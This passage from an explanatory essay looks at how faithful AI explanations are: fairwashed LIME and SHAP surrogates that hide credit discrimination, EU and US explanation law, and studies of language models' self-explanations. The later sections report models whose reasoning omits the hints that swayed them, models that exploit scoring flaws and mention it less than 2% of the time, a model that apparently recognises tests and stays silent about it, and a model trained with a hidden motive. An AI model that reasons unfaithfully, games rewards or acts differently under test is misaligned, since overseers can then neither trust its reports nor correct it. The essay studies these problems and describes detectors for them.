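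A refused applicant would use an explanation to contest the decision or to do better next time, and only a true explanation helps with either. People who deal with each other for years have a reason to be truthful, because a false explanation would make others trust them less later. But the applicant usually gets one explanation and no further contact, so the lender risks little by giving a false one. Nobody can check the explanation against a correct one either, because a complicated model has no single correct way to divide credit among its features. The lender can therefore pick a convenient explanation from many defensible ones without tampering with anything.

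Bordt and colleagues list four choices that give the lender this freedom: the explanation tool, its settings, the exact model, and the reference data. On German Credit, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a gradient-boosting model also worked for a logistic regression. On breast-cancer data, the SHAP charts of a model with 96% accuracy looked much like those of a model with 36% accuracy that was trained on random labels. They compared example charts by eye, so this result is more an illustration than a measurement.

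The choice of reference data is the easiest to illustrate with numbers. Suppose a credit score rises by 2 points for each thousand in savings and falls by 1 point for each thousand of debt. An applicant has 3 thousand in savings and 12 thousand in debt, and the lender explains her score with SHAP.

| Reference group | Average savings | Average debts | Savings contributes | Debts contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
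| All applicants | 5 thousand | 10 thousand | −4 | −2 |
| Applicants of her age | 3.5 thousand | 8 thousand | −1 | −4 |

Both rows are correct, and the lender can name either savings or debts as the main reason.

Some models' decisions do have a true reason. Ms Lane's lender refuses everyone from three postcodes, including hers, so an explanation that names her time in the job as the reason is false. Even for a complicated model, the ambiguity is about how much each input contributed to the decision. Whether she would have got the loan at another address still has one answer, which anyone who can query the model can find.

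Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions herself. She needs that access even to check that an explanation has anything to do with the decision. They give the same advice if she also has the source code and training data. She can rule out a rigged explanation tool by reading the code, but she cannot learn from it which of several reasonable settings is correct. They admit that researchers do not yet know how much an examiner can establish from queries alone.

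This advice suits an examiner who is looking for discrimination. But to check whether the lender gave its customers accurate reasons, an examiner still has to read the explanations and compare them with what the model does.

### One explanation or several

Most people who receive an explanation cannot query the model. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare them to someone turned away from a nightclub. A bouncer who rejects people for their skin colour will not admit it and may blame their shoes instead.

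A company can automatically generate explanations that hide discrimination. After making a discriminatory decision, it builds a second model that ignores the prohibited features but gives this one person the same result, and explains that model instead. For decision trees, Le Merrer and Trédan do this by replacing each question about a prohibited feature with the branch that the person's answer leads to. Many models are suitable, because for a yes-or-no decision, half of all possible models that ignore the prohibited features agree with the real one about any given person.

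Like Ms Lane, the person can check only that the explanation fits her own case, so a single explanation can never expose the deception.

An auditor or a court can show that a model used a prohibited feature by comparing two cases. If two people match on every permitted feature but get different decisions, a prohibited feature must have made the difference, provided the company did not change its model between the two decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair and prove that every model that uses a prohibited feature has at least one.

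To see how hard such pairs are to find, they trained 30 neural networks on German Credit and treated four features as prohibited. They took 50 real profiles, gave each one the prohibited features of the other 49 in turn, and counted how often the decision changed. If a share p of pairs are incoherent, the chance of finding none in n pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the last column.

| Feature replaced | Incoherent pairs | Pairs needed for a 99% chance of finding one |
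|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | about 250 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | about 1,700 |
| Age | 1.40% | about 330 |
| Foreign-worker status | 2.27% | about 200 |
| All four together | 4.25% | about 110 |

Le Merrer and Trédan's own figures, from 160 to 2,555 pairs, are about 50% larger. They correspond to a 99.9% chance, not the 99% that the paper gives.

The conclusion that detection is hard holds for a customer with one application to make. A regulator with access to the model could run 1,700 pairs in moments, unless the company limited the number of queries. But the share of incoherent pairs varied a lot between networks, so some would need far more queries than the table suggests. A search that finds no incoherent pairs also does not prove that a model has none.

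Customers could also pool their experiences. Ms Lane's lender approved 700 applicants, 30 of whom had been in their jobs for less than two years. If she could question 100 approved applicants picked at random, she would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one of those 30, whose loan would contradict the rule "refuse anyone with less than two years in their current job".

This works only because the lender stated a strict rule. Le Merrer and Trédan's method depends on the assumption that an explanation holds for everyone it describes. LIME and SHAP produce lists of contributions, not rules. Had the lender sent Ms Lane a SHAP list with time in the job at the top, the lender could say that the other applicant's savings had made up for that applicant's short time in the job. A pair of cases can refute such a list only if the two people match on everything else.

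### Checks and the access they need

An investigator's access determines which checks she can run.

| Check | What she needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a surrogate's errors between groups | The surrogate, the model's decisions and each person's group | The surrogate makes the model look fairer than it is |
| Change a feature and rerun the model | Queries to the model the company really uses | The feature changed this decision |
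| Verify a cryptographic proof | The company's cooperation, but not the model | The company ran the agreed explanation method on the model it registered |
| Count outcomes by group | Decisions and each person's group | The size of the gap |

The first check compares a surrogate's errors across groups, because fairwashing skews them. In the earlier example of 200 applicants, the flattering surrogate's errors all went against men and in favour of women, whereas an honest surrogate's errors should be more evenly mixed. In *Washing the Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) built a detector that measures how much a surrogate's errors differ between groups, and found that the difference was significantly larger for deliberately fairwashed surrogates than for honest ones. They report that the detector also worked against a company that knew about it and tried to evade it.

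Testing the surrogate on new applicants would be a poor substitute for the detector, since Aïvodji and colleagues showed that surrogates making a model look fairer than it is carry over to new cases and even to other models. The detector adds evidence that the explanation is misleading, which a simple count of the model's approvals doesn't provide, but it doesn't show that anyone intended to mislead.

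A company could also answer an auditor's queries with a different model from the one its customers face. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) considers how auditors might use other, imperfect sources of data to catch this. Cryptography offers a stricter guarantee. In the *ExpProof* (2025) protocol, a company publishes a commitment, a short code computed from its model that will no longer match if the company swaps in another model. It then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each explanation, which lets the recipient verify that the company did the calculation correctly on the committed model, without revealing the model. *ExpProof* adapts LIME to reduce the computation these proofs need, and shows that the protocol is feasible for neural networks and random forests.

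The proof verifies the calculation and the model, but the explanation can still be unfaithful. LIME's standard code can list an applicant's income band as counting in her favour when the model refused her because of her income, and a proof would certify that the list was computed correctly. If a company commits to a model that behaves harmlessly on artificial cases, the proof will also certify the resulting misleading explanation. Fixing the settings in advance would stop a company from choosing a new explanation for each complaint, but the company could still choose settings that suit it overall. Other researchers have used zero-knowledge proofs to verify the fairness of a confidential model, which answers an investigator's question about discrimination more directly.

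An auditor can compare approval rates without an explanation or access to the model. At Ms Lane's lender, a random sample of 100 applicants from each group would show approval rates of about 40% and 90%, a gap of 50 percentage points with a margin of error of about 11. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a proposal to treat a model as discriminatory if one group's rate is less than 80% of the other's, and here the ratio is 44%. The choice of surrogate cannot change these rates. But an auditor cannot tell from them whether the lender can justify the gap, or why it refused any particular person.

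The investigator also needs to know which group each person belongs to, and many companies do not record ethnicity. In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act to let companies process such sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, adds safeguards such as limits on re-using the data. For most companies, the provision permits this processing but does not require them to look for bias.

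### What companies owe people in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues wrote that the courts had not yet settled whether this included an explanation of an individual decision. The phrase "to obtain an explanation" appears only in a recital, a part of the preamble without the binding force of the articles.

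An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in case C-203/22 that she is entitled to an explanation that lets her understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form she can follow. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that the company need not disclose the algorithm itself. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must inform an authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*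 (2025).

The CJEU's judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) suggests that a company could tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result, though it does not rule on LIME or SHAP. A company can find this out without a surrogate, by changing the data and rerunning its model. A list of SHAP values would probably fall short on its own, because a customer cannot tell from "savings: −4" how the assessment worked or what would have changed it. An explanation that names a factor the model ignores describes a procedure the company did not apply, so Ms Lane's letter should fail however well the rule fits other applicants.

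Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, a right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's current text, the organisation using the system must clearly explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, concludes that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right does. Article 86 should therefore matter most when a person makes the final decision, such as a loan officer who has seen the system's score. A LIME or SHAP list could help describe the score, but not how the officer used it.

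It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act's general application date was 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, but the postponement covers only three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so as the Act is worded, it has applied since 2 August 2026.

Two other provisions may leave Article 86 with little effect for now. The rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are among those postponed. If a system is already in use before the Chapter III rules apply, the Act covers its private operator only if the operator significantly changes the system's design after that date. Read literally, this means that a private lender would have no obligations under Article 86 for a system it uses today until it made such a change. The recital that explains the delay does not mention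 Article 86, and BEUC had already asked for official guidelines on the article in January.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law requires something much closer to the output of LIME or SHAP. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons. The official commentary requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must include every principal reason, even one that will puzzle the applicant, such as the age of her car, and may not simply state that she failed to reach a qualifying score. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against her.

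A short list of features therefore has the right form, but it must also be accurate. Ms Lane's letter would break the rule because it lists time in the job, which played no part in the decision. SHAP with independent filling-in would give that feature no credit and could produce an accurate letter. For a more complicated model, "principal" is ambiguous, as in the example where the reference group determined whether savings or debts came first.

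In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that a model's complexity does not excuse them from giving accurate reasons for their decisions. A note added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The circular also quoted court decisions saying that the duty to explain discourages discrimination. That effect depends on lenders expecting someone to check their reasons.

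On 12 May 2025 the Bureau withdrew the circular along with 66 other guidance documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) reports that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The Act, Regulation B and its commentary still require accurate reasons, but lenders no longer have the regulator's explicit warning about post-hoc methods. A National Consumer Law Center article, updated two weeks after the withdrawal, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC, 2025).

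Even accurate reasons may not reveal discrimination. A letter that named Ms Lane's postcode would meet the rule without mentioning that most people refused because of it belonged to an ethnic minority. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that the rent and employment records lenders use can also act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

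Colorado will require a different kind of disclosure starting on 1 January 2027. Banks will have to show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them a loan, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This would help an applicant whose salary the bank had recorded wrongly. But Ms Lane would probably find both her postcode and her starting date in the data, with nothing to show which had decided her application.

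## Do language models explain themselves more faithfully?

A lender could give Ms Lane's application to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, and ask for a decision with reasons. LIME and SHAP explain a model from the outside, using only its inputs and outputs. A language model writes its reasons with the same network that makes the decision, so one might expect those reasons to be more faithful.

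### Four kinds of account

People read four kinds of text as a language model's explanation of itself:

- A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The model then uses this text as part of its input when it writes the answer.
- A requested explanation comes after the answer, when a user asks for reasons.
- A reasoning summary is a condensed version of the chain of thought, which some products show to users in place of the full text.
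- An activation translation is an English description of the numbers inside the network at one point in a text. A separately trained model writes it.

The activation translation is the closest to LIME's surrogate because training fits it to the original model, though to the model's activations instead of its outputs. Nobody fits a requested explanation to the decision it describes, but readers use it like a surrogate, to predict what the model would do in similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging it by how well it supports those predictions.

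If a model's answer depends on its chain of thought, the chain is part of the decision process, not a surrogate for it. But if the answer is in effect determined before the model writes any reasoning, the chain is a post-hoc explanation, even though it appears before the answer. A summary of the chain represents only its text, so the summary can be perfectly accurate even when the chain is unfaithful.

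### Carrying the one

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how the company's own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model ran two calculations in parallel, one that roughly estimated the total and another that worked out the last digit exactly. For example, if the estimate put the total between 90 and 99, the answer would have to be 95, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5 and 95 is the only number in that range that does.

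When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

This explanation is plausible because most readers would do the sum that way. It also has perfect fidelity whenever the model adds correctly, since both methods give the same total. As with the two features that are always equal, comparing outputs cannot reveal that the explanation describes the wrong process. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding. If so, the explanation describes how people add and would have been the same whatever method the network used.

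People make similar mistakes when they explain their own choices. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes experiments by Johansson and colleagues in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers then secretly swapped the photographs, and many participants gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers could tell that these reasons were wrong because they had recorded the original choice.

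Claude's written reasoning was faithful in another of Anthropic's examples. When asked for the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, and the researchers found that step inside the network. But when asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that they found no trace of. If the prompt contained a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer.

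These findings rest partly on a surrogate. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the calculations with a more readable network trained to imitate the original model, then checked some results on the original. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the original answered "Austin", but it answered "Sacramento" when they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California. Anthropic warns that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. The failure to find a cosine calculation is therefore weaker evidence than the addition example, in which the researchers found what the model did instead.

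### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can also test a chain of thought by adding a cue to the prompt that could influence the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) used cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the reasoning did not mention them, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026).

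*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut the chain of thought short after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. If the answer is the same however early the cut comes, the model had probably reached it before writing the reasoning. The paper notes that this does not settle whether the reasoning is faithful, since reasons written after a conclusion can still be the ones that led to it.

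In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. According to Young, it did so in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not a reliable sign of faithfulness.

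Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on model family and training method than on size. The exact figures are uncertain because three automatic methods of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

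The result also depends on the type of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A test that used only harmful hints would have made its reasoning look almost completely faithful.

Young's results also matter for reasoning summaries, since most users see a short text and not the full chain. By a keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed. Young takes this as a sign that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who read only the answer would usually not learn about the hint. These answers are not developer-provided summaries, so a good summary might do better. But a summary can include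 only influences that appear in the chain, and it may omit some of those.

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues used pairs of ordinary questions with opposite answers in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model answered "no" 198 times out of 200, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, which it is, the model still answered "no" 126 times out of 200. In one of these answers, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

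The researchers gave 4,834 such pairs to 15 leading models and one model that had not been trained to follow instructions, and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on similar questions. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest when it wrote out extended reasoning, at 0.04%, or two pairs.

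Claude 3.7 Sonnet did very well on this test and badly on the hint test. The two results are compatible because the hint test counted only cases in which a hint changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues counted all their pairs, including the many for which the model had learned the relevant facts.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the contradictions could also arise because different wording leads the model to recall different facts, in which case its stated reasoning may still be faithful. As evidence against this, they found that the network partly encodes the leaning towards "yes" or "no" before any reasoning begins.

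All these tests depend on the model making a mistake. Mayne and colleagues point out that newer models follow planted hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to study. They quote Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning was faithful.

### Stated reasons and SHAP values

Another way to check a language model's stated reasons is to compare them with SHAP values. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) gave four small open-weight models details of companies, loans and financial licences, and asked for the probability that each company would go bankrupt, each loan would be repaid and each licence would expire. They also asked each model whether each feature would have a positive, negative or neutral effect. They then computed SHAP values for the models' predictions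 and checked whether each feature's SHAP values rose or fell as the feature increased.

When the researchers also asked for a short rationale, the stated effects matched the SHAP values for an average of 57% of features with Gemma-2-9B, 47% with Llama-3.2-3B, 37% with Mistral-7B and 29% with Qwen-2.5-7B. Random guessing would match 33%. The three tasks had only 47 numerical features in total, so only Gemma's score is clearly above chance. In one example, Qwen's answer gave a positive effect for the most important feature in its bankruptcy predictions, but SHAP showed a strongly negative one.

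These mismatches are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they seem. The prompt asked what effect a feature would have "on the classification task", which a model could read as asking about companies in general rather than about its own predictions. The SHAP values were also rough estimates and had the problems of independent filling-in. The models predicted poorly too, in some cases no better than chance, so they may not have used a feature in any consistent way that they could describe. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) also asked for a rationale for each prediction, using records from the lender LendingClub. They again report that the models' explanations often did not match the SHAP values.

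*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compared self-explanations with outside tools on a different task, deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. With three language models and ten datasets, the outside tools, one of which adapts LIME, gave considerably more trustworthy explanations. But the researchers measured the faithfulness of feature rankings by deleting features, and the LIME-based tool builds its rankings by hiding features, so the test probably favoured that tool.

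Self-explanations take less computation than SHAP explanations. AlMarri and colleagues estimate that one SHAP explanation with 21 features takes about 440 runs of the language model, while a self-explanation can come with the answer in a single run. Teofili and colleagues therefore use the model's stated reasons to decide which features an outside tool should test first. This reduces the computation by up to a factor of ten and produces explanations of similar quality. Because the method treats self-explanations as guesses to check, they can be useful even if many are wrong.

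### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Mayne and colleagues make the strongest case for self-explanations. They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, descriptions of people from datasets such as Adult Income and asked for a yes-or-no prediction with an explanation. Five other language models then predicted what the first model would answer for a similar real person, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The measure of success is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

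gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

Every model's explanations helped predict its answers, with gains from 11% to 37%. The average gain was lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6%, and highest for diabetes, at 43%. Some of the shortfall from 100% was unavoidable, because models do not always give the same answer twice. For the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor would have reached a gain of 78%, while the model's explanations achieved 36%.

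A high gain does not prove that an explanation is faithful. Suppose someone guesses that the lender approved all 1,000 past applicants, and is right 70% of the time. If they instead apply the rule about time in the job from the explanation Ms Lane received, their accuracy rises to 95%. The gain is 0.25/0.30, or 83%, although the lender's model ignores time in the job. Mayne and colleagues made their test harder by comparing people who differed in at most two features. But they used only real people, among whom correlated features seldom vary separately.

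To test whether the model has any advantage in explaining itself, they also replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from self-explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
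| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of self-knowledge. But the advantage is small. Another model's explanation produced 88% to 95% of the same gain, so most of the benefit came from sensible reasons that any capable model could supply. The rest could reflect some access to the model's own workings, or it could arise because a model that generally treats age as important in heart disease will both act on age and mention it.

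Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it was following a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

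Explanations that hide discrimination, as this one appears to, do not seem typical. In the income task, explanations were no more likely to mislead when the two people differed in sex, race or age, but were more likely to when they differed in education or occupation. Mayne and colleagues conclude that explanations mislead mostly because it is hard to put into words how a model reasons about the features most relevant to the task. They add that their tests gave models no clear reason to misreport their reasoning, so the results may not hold where such a reason exists.

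### When the answer depends on the written steps

Written reasoning has one advantage over any outside tool because it can produce the answer. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested how often it does. They had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in steps, such as 111 + 400 = 511 and then 511 + 30 = 541. They changed one digit, turning the second 511 into 611, and checked whether the next sum became 641.

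On average, the model followed the altered number 39% of the time. Even at the end, when it only had to copy the total, it gave the original answer about half the time. Kang and colleagues conclude that it had reached that answer independently of the text, though it may also have relied on earlier steps they had left unchanged.

They then let the model continue freely after a change. In a sample of 60 continuations, it openly corrected the error in 73% and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3%. In the other 23%, it reached the right answer without admitting the error. In one of these, it rewrote 252 + 175 as 252 + 500 − 325, which used the false number and still gave 427.

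The changes themselves may have caused some of this behaviour. When Kang and colleagues altered the number partway through the network's processing instead of in the text, the model usually followed the altered number. This suggests that the network checks the text early on and stops relying on a step that looks wrong. It might have used the same step if the step had been left alone. LIME has a similar problem, because a model's behaviour on altered inputs can differ from its behaviour on real ones.

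Kang and colleagues chose addition because the model might be able to do it without writing out any steps. They expect a model to need written steps on harder problems. Mistakes in those steps would tend to produce wrong answers, and someone reading the steps would see part of the actual calculation. Young cites a related argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can help people spot misbehaviour even if it does not reflect everything in the network.

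Language models can still give unfaithful reasoning on hard problems. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models solving difficult mathematics sometimes reached the correct answer through a plainly illogical step and presented the result as a proof. When asked about the step separately, the same models classified it as illogical.

Even if a model needs to write out its steps to reach an answer, those steps can also be accurate and still omit what decided the case. A language model assessing Ms Lane's loan might have to write out her income, debts and monthly repayments to work out what she could afford, but it would not have to mention that her postcode had tipped the decision.

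One way to ensure that a model's written steps produce its answer is to have a program carry them out. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates the question into code, and running the code gives the answer. The code is then a faithful account of how the answer was produced, like the readable models that Rudin recommends. But the method does not explain why the model wrote that particular code, and it does not suit questions that are hard to translate into code.

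### Translating a network's internal numbers

Another approach bypasses the model's own account. While a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild. The measure of success is

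1 − (squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (squared error of always guessing the average activation)

This is the same kind of score as the R² used for LIME's variants, where 1 is a perfect match. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how the company used these translations when it checked Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The translations suggested that the network was treating the user as a foreign speaker, which led researchers to faulty training data in which translated questions had untranslated answers. In a separate test, automated investigators tried to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with translations and less than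 3% without them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions correspond to something the model uses. When one description indicated that the model was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited it to refer to a mouse. They converted the change back into numbers and added it to the network. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

However, the translations contain many false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6. Claims about the general theme of the text were true 64% of the time, but claims about particular people or things were true only 28% of the time, and claims about details 24%. In one of Anthropic's examples, the translation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text.

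The same article describes an experiment showing that the rebuilding score reveals little about accuracy. Before the main training, the translator learns from Claude's guesses about what a model might be attending to. The experimenters trained one translator on ordinary guesses and another on guesses they had asked Claude to make false.

| Initial guesses | Final rebuilding score | Claims true of the text |
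|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The translator trained on falsehoods did almost as well. Its descriptions usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough to rebuild much of the activation. This was a small, older model with little training data, so the low rates of true claims may not apply to larger systems. But a high rebuilding score is a poor guide to accuracy in both cases, since Anthropic's translator for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims despite a lower score of 0.61.

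Šekrst and Geld explain why this can happen. A description might read "this state responds to words like 'sorry', and the model is deciding to soften bad news". The second copy may be able to find the right activation from the mention of "sorry" alone, so the rest could be false without lowering the score. A description can thus identify an activation without explaining what it does, just as a surrogate can match a model's outputs for the wrong reasons.

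Longer training does not reliably fix this. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that it made translations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added unsupported details. Chen proposes a different training signal that keeps most of the benefit and limits these details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether translations can reveal that a hint misled a model, which chains of thought often omit. They improved the results by using activations from several places in the network and reduced the number of false claims, but longer training worsened performance on some of their tests.

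Anthropic recommends looking for recurring themes in the translations and confirming them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this works best in the least important cases. Researchers could check the replies in Russian against the training data, but they have no independent record of a model's hidden aims.

### Readers of written explanations

Most people who read a language model's reasons can't check the network or the full reasoning. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to factual questions and the reasoning behind them. Some of the reasoning contained a planted error. In one case, the answer correctly stated that Miami is not on the West Coast, but the reasoning placed Miami in California.

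People accepted 94% of the answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. They also trusted the flawed versions slightly less, so they noticed some of the errors. Because all the answers were correct, the study does not show that bad reasoning leads people to false conclusions. The tone of the reasoning mattered about as much as its quality. People accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended with a sentence expressing confidence and 84% when it ended with one expressing doubt.

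*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2026 studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, which found that a language model's explanation often persuades people even when its answer is wrong. This fits Bansal and colleagues' results on logic questions. A researcher wrote the arguments for those questions by hand, but a language model can produce an argument for any answer.

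Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating self-explanations as arguments to weigh, without assuming that they describe the model's reasoning. A doctor, for example, could ask a model for the evidence for and against each diagnosis before deciding. This suits people who can judge the subject for themselves, but a refused loan applicant needs to know why the lender's system refused her, and she can't learn that from a good argument for refusing someone like her. Herrewijnen and colleagues also accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

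### How the comparison with LIME and SHAP holds up

The accounts differ in what rewards their accuracy and in whether they can affect the decision.

| Account | What it is built or trained to do | Can it affect the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Match the model's outputs near one case | No |
| SHAP | Divide an output by a fixed rule | No |
| Chain of thought | Lead to good answers, and sometimes please readers | Yes |
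| Requested explanation | Read as a helpful reply | No, if it comes after the decision |
| Activation translation | Allow an accurate rebuild of the activation | No |

A wrong step in a chain of thought can cause a wrong answer, which might alert someone to the error. A wrong LIME coefficient can't be noticed this way, because the coefficients have no effect on the lender's decisions. When a model needs its written steps to reach an answer, training it to give right answers also favours accurate steps. The same training doesn't favour accuracy in an explanation requested afterwards, because that explanation can be wrong without changing the answer.

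With LIME and SHAP, any motive to mislead comes from whoever chooses the settings or builds the model. Training can push a language model towards misleading explanations without anyone choosing them. If people reward replies they find convincing, training favours plausible reasons whether or not they are faithful. Rewarding only results can also lead to unfaithful explanations. Young reports that when Chen, Benton and colleagues trained models that learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of their answers, the models mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

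Training for human approval is not the only cause of unfaithful explanations. In Arcuschin and colleagues' test, a Llama model without such training contradicted itself on 3.3% of pairs, compared with 2.1% for a related model that had it. Mayne and colleagues also found signs that explanations may become more faithful during the later stages of training.

The closest parallel with LIME and SHAP is that language models may also behave differently when tested. Slack and colleagues' deceptive models needed a purpose-built detector to tell artificial cases from real ones, but language models may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Anthropic's translations suggested that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a standard programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations, and it often did not mention this in its reasoning. Šekrst and Geld object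 that the network may only be registering that test questions look artificial. But that would be enough for a model to behave differently in tests, since Slack and colleagues' detector also only registered that cases looked artificial.

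## When is a simplified explanation honest?

Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so omission alone cannot make it dishonest. Scientists also rely on simplified accounts they know are false. Philosophers disagree about whether it is equally acceptable to use surrogates.

### A false law that works

The ideal gas law relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas:

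P × V = n × R × T

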